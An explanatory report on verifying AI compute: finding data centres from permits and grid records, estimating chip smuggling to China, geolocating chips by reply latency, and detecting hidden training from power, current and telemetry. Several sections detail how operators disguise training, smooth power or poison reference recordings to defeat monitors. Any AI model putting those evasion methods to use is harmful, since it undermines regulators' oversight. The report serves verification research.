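The operator of a large data centre has to file some paperwork whether or not it wants publicity. Air-quality permits are among the most useful of these documents. American sites normally need one because their diesel backup generators pollute the air, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup to cover the site's peak demand, so 40 generators of 2.5 MW would suggest a peak demand of about 100 MW. Epoch AI warns that some sites, increasingly including the largest, have much less backup, so this estimate can be far too low.

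Gas turbines need air permits, and the applications often contain blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of planned buildings. An image cannot show these details before the land is cleared. Building and water permits can add more, such as the flow of cooling water at Google's Omaha site. Epoch AI also found a tax agreement useful for studying the Goodnight data centre of Crusoe, which builds AI data centres.

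Grid records can reveal a site early, because a large data centre usually needs a connection to the grid. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported large new loads in 2024, many of them data centres. A connection request is weaker evidence than a finished substation, since a developer can apply in several places and build in only one. Utility statements can confirm how much power a site will get, as at Colossus in Memphis.

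Suppliers and builders also disclose information about compute facilities. The construction company Mortenson discussed its work on Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, and Crusoe gave both the power capacity and the number of GPUs at the Stargate site in Abilene in its impact report for 2024. Direct chip counts are rare. They are valuable because analysts don't have to guess which chips a building holds, but they still come from companies with a reason to impress investors.

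The Abilene site shows how far such records can narrow an estimate. Epoch AI had six sources for the site's total power, some direct reports and others its own calculations from cooling or chips. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Most sites have fewer sources to compare. Permits also describe plans, which can change. Microsoft, for example, paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

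Customs data can show signs of smuggling between countries, because every legal shipment should appear as an export in one country's statistics and as an import in the other's. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. That seems plausible, because a smuggler has to deceive the authorities outside China, while selling the chips inside China is legal. However, two countries' figures can also differ because their customs offices classify or value the same goods differently, or because one of them records goods in transit under another country.

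All these records are less complete outside the United States. Permit publication varies between local governments within the United States and even more between countries, and some sites have no permits online. Epoch AI says that without permits it cannot see as clearly what an operator plans to build, especially before construction starts. A rival state could also stop publishing permits.

Sites below 100 MW are the other weak point. They get less news coverage, and Epoch AI expects that there are many of them and that together they could hold a significant amount of computing. The regulator's 50,000 chips would need about 87 MW of IT power, so a second site of the same size would be near this threshold. An operator trying to avoid detection could use much smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together.

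### How many chips have been smuggled

Smuggling tests chip accounting under realistic conditions, since smugglers try to make the records look right. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers buy the chips through companies outside China, so the sales records are accurate about the number of chips but wrong about where they end up.

The most detailed public estimate, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, is that AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled to China through 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all AI computing power in China and about 3 percent of the world's. Epoch AI used two methods to reach this estimate.

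The first route counts chips that left the legal supply chain. Epoch AI added up the chips alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then divided by the share of smuggling that it thinks comes to light. It puts that share between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent (a note in the same study gives 10 to 60). The median draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. If 200,000 of the alleged chips reached China, the total would be 2 million with a share of 10 percent, 800,000 with 25 percent and 250,000 with 80 percent. Epoch AI's median estimate from this route is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

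The second method multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives a median estimate of about 700,000 chips.

Other estimates are lower, but their intervals overlap with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, examined online marketplaces in its study, CNAS (2025). It found 132 Chinese listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, and it described these data as patchy and probably unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the think tank's estimate to 2025. Epoch AI converted all three to the same unit:

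| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement is weaker support than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its black-market model from CNAS. Epoch AI's two routes also probably count some of the same chips. Epoch AI averaged the two routes, but the narrower interval this produces is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent. The safest conclusion is probably that smuggling involves at least a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents, and even that depends on allegations that courts have mostly not yet tested.

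In March 2026, in one of the largest cases, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro is not a defendant. It is less clear how many of the servers reached China. The indictment specifies $510 million worth, according to Epoch AI, but also describes most of the servers as diverted.

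The indictment also describes how the group deceived an officer of the US Department of Commerce, who came in December 2025 to inspect servers that were supposedly in storage but had already gone to China. The group showed the officer dummies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) adds that these were non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The sampling formula for inspections assumes that an inspector recognises a missing chip on sight, and that assumption failed here. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether the equipment works, examine the stickers for tampering and verify who is showing them around.

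### Locating a chip by the speed of its reply

A verifier can get evidence of a chip's location if the chip is switched on and connected to a network. The verifier sets up a landmark server at a known place, which sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip (this is called attestation), and because the number is random, no one can prepare the reply in advance. The server measures how long the exchange takes.

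Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. The chip can therefore be no farther away than

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km/ms ÷ 2.

If a signal takes 10 ms to travel from a server to a chip and back, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Measurements from several servers each give a circle on the map, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains.

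When a server times a chip's reply to check its location, the operator can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up to make the chip look nearer. Suppose an operator claims a chip is in Johor, Malaysia, when it is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A server in Johor would wait at least 26 ms for a reply through fibre, whereas a chip in Johor could answer in a few milliseconds. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence for the declared location, but a slow one proves little because an honest operator may have a slow network.

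The argument assumes that nobody has copied the chip's key and that the signal travels through fibre. Scher and Thiergart consider copying the key the main security problem, because an operator with the key could have an ordinary computer in Johor answer in the chip's name. Radio and laser links through air or space can approach 300 km per millisecond, so if the operator has such links, the safe limit for 10 ms is 1,500 km.

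Measured accuracy depends mostly on how near the landmarks are. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested the method on rented machines using RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices. With 168 devices around the world, their location estimate for a machine with an Nvidia B200 was within 44 km of its declared data centre. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 ms, which limits the distance to 79 km. For a machine with an older V100, the nearest useful landmark limited the distance to 298 km, and the estimate was within 270 km. For both machines, the method rejected all 11 false locations they tried.

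A simpler test, which sent signals from a rented machine to 30 distant servers, did much worse. Its tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. It ruled out cities such as Sydney and New York, but accepted Reykjavik as well as the declared site in Sofia.

These figures measure how accurate the timing is, not how well it resists cheating. The false locations were other points on the map, and nobody moved a machine or tried to fake its position. For the B200, the devices also timed a connection to the host computer, not a signed reply from the chip. One device had to be discarded because it reported a reply that was impossibly fast for its distance, presumably because its registered position was wrong. In a real scheme, a landmark with a false position could make a distant chip look near, so the verifier has to control or at least check the landmarks. *Chip location verification is the new export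 control battleground*, an article in the online magazine Transformer, mentions a successful demonstration with signed replies from H100s but doesn't give its accuracy.

An accuracy of 44 km is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it would not help the regulator if the operator had put 10,000 of the 50,000 chips in another building 20 km away. The method also cannot locate chips that are switched off. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective but note that it reveals little during shipping and storage, which is where the Super Micro servers supposedly were when the inspector came. A verifier could treat a chip as suspicious if it doesn't respond for a long time, but broken and stored chips don't respond either. They suggest using the timing checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

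### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already offers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can locate its chips. Customers install the software on their servers, and it sends Nvidia an inventory and readings such as temperature and power. Nvidia describes it mainly as a way to keep large numbers of chips running well. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that the software can also infer which country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers.

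The software was optional at first. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use it, so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool then covered more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. The signed integrity checks work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Epoch AI estimates that about 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

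The Chip Security Act, a proposed American law, would require some kind of check. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and a House of Representatives committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account.

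The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips that companies send abroad. By early December 2026 it was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which still needed final votes.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) accepted regular on-site audits or certifications by an American company as alternatives to timing checks. If the final rules do the same, exporters could comply without any chip responding to a landmark server, and the Super Micro dummies show how an audit can go wrong. Exporters may still choose timing checks to save money, since Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, found them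 to be the cheapest option.

Enforcement would also need staff. The US Congressional Budget Office estimates that the extra work under the bill would occupy ten full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031 (CBO, 2026). That is a small staff and budget for following up alarms from many thousands of chips, even if the false-alarm rate is low.

The requirement would apply when a company exports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover restricted chips already in China or chips that China makes itself. The first gap would shrink if sales kept growing 2.5 times per year, because after two years, chips sold before the law would make up only about a sixth of all the computing power sold to date. The law would make it possible to locate chips but not to disable them. Foster plans to propose a stricter system in 2027, in which each advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it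 could connect.

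## Power measurements that show what chips are doing

Power measurements are the best-developed outside evidence of whether a chip is training a model, which a location check cannot show. Training and inference use power in different patterns. A verifier can record the pattern with its own instrument, either a meter on the cable that supplies the whole site or a probe clamped around one chip's supply cable. Chips also measure their own power use, but those readings pass through software that the operator controls.

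### Why training has a beat

In a large training run, the chips have to exchange their results before any of them can begin the next step, so power use rises and falls with each step, about once a second.

During inference, the servers' power use fluctuates, perhaps strongly, but at many frequencies at once rather than in a shared rhythm. Customers send requests at random moments, the answers differ in length, and the serving software adds and drops requests at every step. The servers also don't have to wait for one another.

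Sources disagree about how far the power falls during the exchange. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, built a model of training power for studies of grid stability. In it, computing fills 55 to 80 percent of each cycle and the power drops by about 30 percent in between. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes hardware to protect the grid from these swings, gives a drop of 80 to 95 percent for large clusters. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) instead describes the exchange as a brief spike. Whether the power falls or rises matters little for detection, because a test for a beat detects any regular repetition.

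There is good evidence that such rhythms are visible from outside a real site. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) reports swings of up to hundreds of megawatts within seconds, which grid engineers treat as a threat to stable voltage. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, reviews a year of measurements by Dominion, a utility that supplies the data centres of Northern Virginia. The measurements contained a swing that repeated every two and a half seconds, a frequency of 0.40 hertz (Hz). Engineers first took it for a grid stability problem, but it turned out to come from the regular working cycle of computers. This finding required no access to a data centre, but it does not establish which job the computers were running.

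One training job can also run across several campuses. All of them then follow the same clock, according to the study of SCADA telemetry (the readings that grid operators collect to run their networks). A shared rhythm in their power use could therefore expose the kind of distributed training run that worries Scher and Thiergart, and grid readings might contain it even for undeclared sites.

### Following the beat at the supply cable

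If a training run's power draw rose and fell at exactly 1 Hz, an analyst could easily find the pattern by splitting the power record into its frequencies and looking for a sharp peak. In real training runs the frequency drifts. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheating processor or a congested network link slows the whole run for seconds or hours. The peak moves as the run's speed changes, and over a few minutes it spreads across a range of frequencies.

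The method that Kimpson and colleagues propose for the site's supply cable comes from passive sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, where researchers also have to follow a faint tone that wanders. It takes a five-minute power record and works as follows:

1. It cuts the record into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each.
2. For each piece, it measures the strength of the power swings at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
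3. It compares each frequency with the typical strength in the same piece. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio, so a frequency with 20 times the typical strength scores about 3.
4. It looks for the best path through the 36 pieces, choosing one frequency in each. The path collects the scores of the frequencies it passes through and loses one point for every step to a neighbouring frequency.
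5. It divides the total by 36 and raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold.

The penalty in the fourth step separates a drifting beat from noise. Suppose a training run speeds up slightly, so that its old frequency now scores 0.5 and the next one scores 3. Switching to the next frequency adds 2.5 points and incurs a penalty of 1, so the best path follows the run. Inference sometimes produces high scores too, but at unrelated frequencies, and the penalties for jumping between them would exceed the points gained. In one simulated inference record, the best path scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91, which was set so that only 1 percent of simulated compliant sites scored higher.

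Kimpson and colleagues tested the tracker on simulated data centres in which one large job used 90 percent of the computing power. The job was training in half of the simulations and inference in the rest. The tracker flagged every training run when the beat was steady or drifted moderately, and 96 percent when the drift was strongest. A simple search for a sharp peak found 98 percent of the runs with a steady beat, but only 23 percent when the beat typically wandered by 0.4 Hz. Even a test given the full simulated spectra could have done only 4 percentage points better than the tracker.

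The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection dropped to 33 percent, because a beat of about 1 Hz then falls between the readings. The two-reading minimum assumes a meter without a filter against fast fluctuations. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range, so a cautious verifier would probably buy a meter faster than the minimum. Existing technology is fast enough, since the grid instruments that Cheerla describes report 30 or 60 times a second.

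### From five minutes to a whole day

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per window gives a compliant site about three false alarms over the 288 windows of a day. The chance that it gets through the day without any is

0.99²⁸⁸ ≈ 5.5%,

so a regulator who treated a single alarm as proof would accuse about 94 percent of innocent sites within a day.

One remedy is for the regulator to investigate only sites that have ten or more alarms in a day. If windows are independent, a compliant site has less than a 0.1 percent chance of reaching that threshold. The table shows the effects of this rule.

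| Share of windows flagged | Expected alarms per day | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (compliant site) | 3 | below 0.1% |
| 2% | 6 | about 7% |
| 7% | 20 | over 99% |
| 27% | 78 | practically certain |

The last row corresponds to the strongest disguise Kimpson and colleagues tried, which hid 73 percent of windows on average. Weak evidence from each window adds up to clear evidence over a day, provided that the tracker flags the site noticeably more often than it would flag a compliant site.

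Kimpson and colleagues use a more flexible test, which the verifier can stop at any time. For each window, they calculate p, the share of compliant windows that score at least as high, and convert it to a factor of 1/(2√p). A window with p = 0.01 gives a factor of 5, and an ordinary one with p = 0.5 gives about 0.7. The test multiplies these factors together over the day and flags the run if the product exceeds 1,000. Five windows with a factor of 5, covering 25 minutes, would be enough. On a compliant site the factors average 1, so the product has at most a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days at compliant sites, the test raised three false alarms.

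The tracker did well against attempts to hide training. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in total, and in 43 of them the tracker still flagged at least 95 percent of windows. They then tested the two most effective disguises over simulated days. The daily test caught every run that used one of them within six hours. It caught 44 percent of the runs that used the other within an hour and 87 percent within a day.

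More observation would not help much with the remaining 13 percent. On average, 73 percent of windows were hidden, but the share varied widely between runs. For some beats the tracker flagged only 1 or 2 percent of windows, no more than at a compliant site. In 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence did not grow over time. A determined operator who chose the right beat, by luck or skill, could therefore train indefinitely without failing this test.

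The two disguises needed 93 and 267 percent more computing than undisguised training to reach the same model quality, so an operator's 30-day run would take 58 or 110 days on the same chips. The disguise that needed 93 percent more was also the more effective one, and some tuning reduced its extra computing to 81 percent. Kimpson and colleagues measured these increases on a language model with 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and they do not know whether the increases would be similar for large models.

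### Other loads with a beat, and ways to lose it

None of the power records came from a real data centre, which is the largest weakness of these results. Ko and Zhu's model of training draws on published measurements, and if power in real clusters drops by 80 to 95 percent during the exchange, the true beat is stronger than the simulated one. The model of inference is less well supported. Kimpson and colleagues wrote it from descriptions of serving software and deliberately made it noisy, but they have not checked it against measurements. The false-alarm rate depends entirely on the behaviour of compliant sites, so a verifier would have to measure it again at each site.

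The power draw of compliant sites may well rise and fall regularly too. In one test, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, including an inference service whose requests arrive in regular waves and a controller that adjusts power in cycles. Three classifiers labelled at least 97 percent of the records from each load as training. A better classifier would not fix this, because the records resemble those from training.

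Some of the rhythms that resemble training should fade in a large site. Kimpson and colleagues measured a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, and found that it came from the chip's own power management. Because this rhythm isn't synchronised between chips, it should be only about 100 times as strong with 10,000 chips as with one, while a synchronised training rhythm grows 10,000-fold. Large batches of inference are harder to distinguish from training, because an operator may run them in step across many servers. A verifier could keep a list of each site's known innocent rhythms, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their detectors, but would need access to the site to compile it.

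Whether a training beat has an innocent explanation also depends on the rules. The regulator's task is easier if a site has been declared inference-only, because any strong training beat contradicts the declaration. If the rules allowed small training runs, the tracker would find those too, and the verifier would have to work out which beat belonged to which job and how large the job was.

The tracker can also fail to detect a training run from its power swings. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements on large H100 jobs in which the swings repeat at intervals ranging from one second to tens of seconds. The tracker searches only for intervals shorter than about 3.3 seconds, so it would miss the slower swings. Kimpson and colleagues say that a verifier could extend the search to slower swings by using longer pieces of the record. They did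 not test training in which the chips do not work in step, which is a more basic gap.

Power smoothing may become the most common problem, because operators have legitimate reasons to install it. Southern Company, an American utility, limits a large site's power swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to Cheerla, and training pulses repeat at frequencies in that range. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that completely removed a large cluster's training pulses to protect the grid and the site's equipment. As more operators do this, smooth power records will become ordinary and will be little help in determining whether a site trains models.

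Partial smoothing is less serious. In the simulations, equipment that removed half of the swing near the beat hardly affected the tracker, while removing 90 to 100 percent cut detection to between 45 and 63 percent in the worst cases. A site with 100 MW of AI load and swings of 30 percent would have to shrink them by about two-thirds to stay within a 10 MW limit, a level between the two tested. If a battery does the smoothing, the verifier can place a second meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. A second meter requires more access than one on the supply cable, and it would not help against smoothing by software, which acts on the chips themselves.

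### The optimizer update on a single chip

The beat in power draw is hard to find on a single chip, because the chip has no others to exchange results with. On one A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a variation of only a few watts in a total of about 370 watts. A probe on a single chip can instead detect the optimizer update, another sign of training.

A training step on one chip has three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes text and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how much each weight contributed to the errors. In the optimizer update, it changes the weights. The update requires little arithmetic but moves a lot of data in and out of memory, so the chip's processing units are less busy and the current briefly dips. Inference consists only of forward passes, so it lacks the dip caused by the update.

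In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of an Nvidia H200, the successor to the H100. They recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million readings per second. The traces cover 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training. They also cover 25 other workloads, such as sorting, copying data and idling.

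The classifier used 30 features from each trace, mostly the shares of the signal in different frequency ranges. None of the features depends on the absolute amount of current. The classifier first labeled each trace as AI work or not, then labeled the AI work as training or inference. For models absent from its training data, it picked the correct one of these three classes 97 percent of the time. Always answering "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time. Accuracy was still about 95 percent with 38,000 readings per second, so the original, more expensive sampling rate was unnecessary.

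Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of training that they had disguised as inference in four ways. The fairest test of their classifier was to train it on three of the disguises and test it on the fourth. When each disguise was left out in turn, the classifier detected at least 99 percent of the disguised training for three of them and 48 to 88 percent for the other. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power from a single optimizer update raised that last figure to at least 98 percent. They designed the rule after seeing which disguise worked, so its success is weaker evidence that it would help detect a new disguise.

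The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so the same amount of training would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. These losses are roughly as large as those at the facility meter, though Gargiulo and Kulp measured lost speed, while Kimpson and colleagues mainly measured less efficient learning.

Two features of the experiment probably made detection easier. Every training trace included at least one complete optimizer update, whereas a single step of a large training run can take much longer than five seconds. The inference workloads were also simpler than a real service, because the models only read prompts and never generated answers.

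*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a later paper, suggests that Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers do not transfer well. Kimpson applied two published versions to his own recordings from an H200. The version trained on disguises labelled every window of honest prompt reading as training. The version without that training mislabelled 2.4 percent of those windows, but it missed one disguised training run entirely. Kimpson's workloads, sampling rate and filtering differed from Gargiulo and Kulp's, which makes this a demanding test, but a verifier would regularly face such differences.

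### Comparing a chip with its declaration

In Kimpson's own approach, the verifier records the current while the chip does the work the operator has declared, and fits a model to those recordings alone. It then monitors the chip and flags anything that looks different. The verifier doesn't need to know what training looks like or anticipate how an operator might disguise it, because a disguise would have to resemble the declared work closely. Scher and Thiergart had described the idea earlier, but Kimpson found no previous experiment that tried it with sensors outside the chip.

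One researcher recorded the current drawn by a single H200 for 23.4 hours. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and idling, and the hidden work was training, both disguised and undisguised. A model classified the recording in five-second windows, and an alarm started when it classified three out of five consecutive windows as unfamiliar.

The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained hidden training, across five kinds of disguise. During one day of continuous monitoring, it also caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among declared inference. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, and half of the alarms came within 3 seconds.

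The method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. There were no false alarms while the chip generated answers, though half an hour is so short that the true rate during generation could be as high as six an hour.

Even one false alarm per probe every 8.8 hours would be too many for a whole site. Probes on all 50,000 of the regulator's chips would produce about 5,700 false alarms an hour. The regulator could monitor a random sample instead. If 1,000 of the chips were secretly training, the inspectors' formula shows that a sample of 115 would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them, and it would produce only about 13 false alarms an hour. However, an operator can see which chips have probes, so the sample would work only if the operator could not move the hidden work to chips without them.

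The reference recordings are the weak point of the method. Kimpson distinguishes between loud and silent failures. When he left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. This is a loud failure, because a verifier would soon notice that something was wrong with the reference.

A monitor can fail without raising any alarms. The verifier needs one set of recordings to teach the model what is normal and a second to set the threshold above which a window counts as suspicious. In one test, Kimpson included idle time only in the second set. Because the model had not learned from any idle time, it rated those recordings as highly unusual, which raised the threshold so far that AI training also fell below it. The monitor missed all 188 training episodes, and it raised no alarms on declared work, just as a perfect monitor would.

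Training can also get into the reference if an operator runs it during the recordings, and the monitor then fails in the same way, without any sign. A verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings. They should cover several days, because a monitor using a reference from one day flagged 29 percent of the same declared work on other days. Kimpson also recommends running known training on the chip from time to time to see whether the monitor responds. This test exposed the faulty threshold immediately, but a monitor that passes it may still miss disguised training, which is harder to detect than ordinary training.

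An alarm from this check means only that the chip did something undeclared. When Kimpson ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. Those alarms would be correct under a rule that permits only declared work, but the declaration would then have to cover everything a chip may do. That is easy for one small model on one chip but could be very laborious for a provider with many models. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, and he did not test how the method scales.

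### How much hidden computing the total energy allows

All of these tests concern the kind of work a chip does. A regulator may also want to know how much work it does. Total energy use gives some evidence of this, since every operation uses energy, and a meter measures the total far more precisely than satellite images could. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a companion paper by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), shows that even a perfect meter would limit hidden computing only weakly.

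The reason is that operations do not have a fixed price. On an A100, the cheapest operation that they measured took 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and the most expensive 19.5, about 25 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the number format, meaning how many digits the chip uses for each number. The values of the numbers also matter. The total energy is

E = (cost per declared operation × declared operations) + (cost per hidden operation × hidden operations) + overhead,

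and the meter gives only E. To avoid accusing honest operators, the verifier has to accept any total that the declared work could explain at its highest plausible cost. If the declared work was in fact cheap, the difference could have paid for hidden work.

The size of this gap follows from three measurements. Suppose the verifier has confirmed that the declared work ran and which number format it used. Its cost is then between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, while a hidden operation may cost as little as 0.51. If the declared work occupies 42 percent of the chip's capacity, the energy leaves room for hidden work of up to

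0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

times the chip's capacity, where 0.26 is the allowance for uncertain overhead. The result can exceed 1 because the chip can handle a more compact number format up to twice as fast as the declared one. At this level of use, the remaining 58 percent of the chip's time would also be just enough for that much hidden work. A chip that the declared work kept completely busy would have no room for any.

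This is the worst case, and perhaps no real program could reach it. Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity in experiments where the total energy matched that of an honest run. The most work that could be hidden from a meter is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 of the chip's capacity. They do not claim that their result carries over to the regulator's site, but if it did, an operator could hide the work of at least 20,000 chips among the 50,000 without using a suspicious amount of energy.

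The limit falls sharply if the verifier knows more than the total:

| What the verifier knows or assumes, each added to the last | Upper limit on hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The true cost of the declared work, from running it again on the verifier's own chips | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as two tested pieces of a real language model | 0.071 |
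| The chip was warm and working throughout, which narrows the overhead | 0.059 |

Only the first row describes something a verifier could do now. Rerunning the work helps only if the verifier also knows the clock speed of the operator's chip, because a faster clock needs a higher voltage, which makes each operation use more energy. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues know of no deployable way to observe the clock speed, although they suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick it up, since a circuit emits radio waves at its switching frequency. The last two rows depend on assumptions about what the operator is hiding, and the verifier can't confirm those assumptions with a meter.

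## Operator logs, chip telemetry and repeated computation

Power measurements can indicate that a chip is training a model, and logs can show which model it is. The operator of a large cluster normally records which job ran on which chips, when it started, and which program and data it used. For a public service, the records can also include what customers asked and what the model answered. If the regulator could rely on these records, it could use them to determine whether the 50,000 chips run only inference. But the operator writes the records, and it would be unlikely to include training that it wanted to hide.

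A regulator may doubt an operator's log because someone may have altered an entry later, an entry may have been false from the start, or some work may never have been logged. Cryptographic checks can detect later alterations with little computation. The regulator can find false entries by repeating some of the computing, but it needs evidence from outside the log to find missing ones.

### Making a log hard to alter

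A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An operator can therefore give the regulator the hash of an entry today and keep the entry itself secret. If the regulator demands the entry a year later, it computes the hash again and compares the two. (If an entry is short enough to guess, the operator adds random characters before hashing it.)

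In an append-only log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so the latest hash depends on the whole log. Suppose the operator sends the regulator the latest hash every midnight. If somebody changes or deletes an entry from March, all the later hashes change and no longer match the regulator's copies. The operator can still rewrite anything it has logged since midnight, but sending hashes more often shortens that period.

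The hashed log commits the operator to one account before the operator knows which entries the regulator will check, but it doesn't guarantee that the account is true. An operator who labels a training job "inference" still gets a valid hash, and a job that was never recorded leaves no gap in the chain.

### What chips report about themselves

The regulator could compare the log with telemetry, which consists of readings of how the chips are running. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether training can be detected from nine readings that Nvidia chips provide once a second, including power, temperature, memory in use and how busy the processor is. Collecting these readings does not slow the chip or reveal weights or data. A more detailed measuring tool that another group used to classify inference makes the work take 13 to 54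 times as long.

The tests covered 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised), 40 inference workloads and 19 non-AI workloads, such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. (A table in the paper lists 16 non-AI workloads. With either number, the counts don't add up to the stated total of 162.) Rahman and Tajdari ran the workloads 1,404 times on nine models of chip. Their classifier correctly labelled 98.2 percent of 30-second windows as training or not, and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the non-training windows as training.

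The 98.2 percent must include nearly all the disguised runs, since the calculation used 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, although the paper presents it as a result for undisguised work. The classifier's training data also usually contained other runs of the same disguise. As with the current probe, a fairer test is to leave one family of disguises out of the training data and try the classifier on that family. In this test, the classifier detected 92.2 percent on average. Rahman and Tajdari had designed two of the families with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. The classifier detected 43 percent of one of these, its worst result, and 87 percent of the other. Keeping the classifier secret is not enough to avoid poor results, since it also detected only 59 percent of a much simpler disguise.

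The classifier was better at detecting training spread over several chips, catching at least 99.6 percent of it even when the disguise was new. That result matters more for large models, although the largest machine tested had eight chips and a large training run uses thousands. The false-alarm rate is a bigger problem. If it were the same everywhere, the classifier would flag about 1,500 of the regulator's 50,000 chips at any moment, even if all of them ran only inference. The regulator could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more training.

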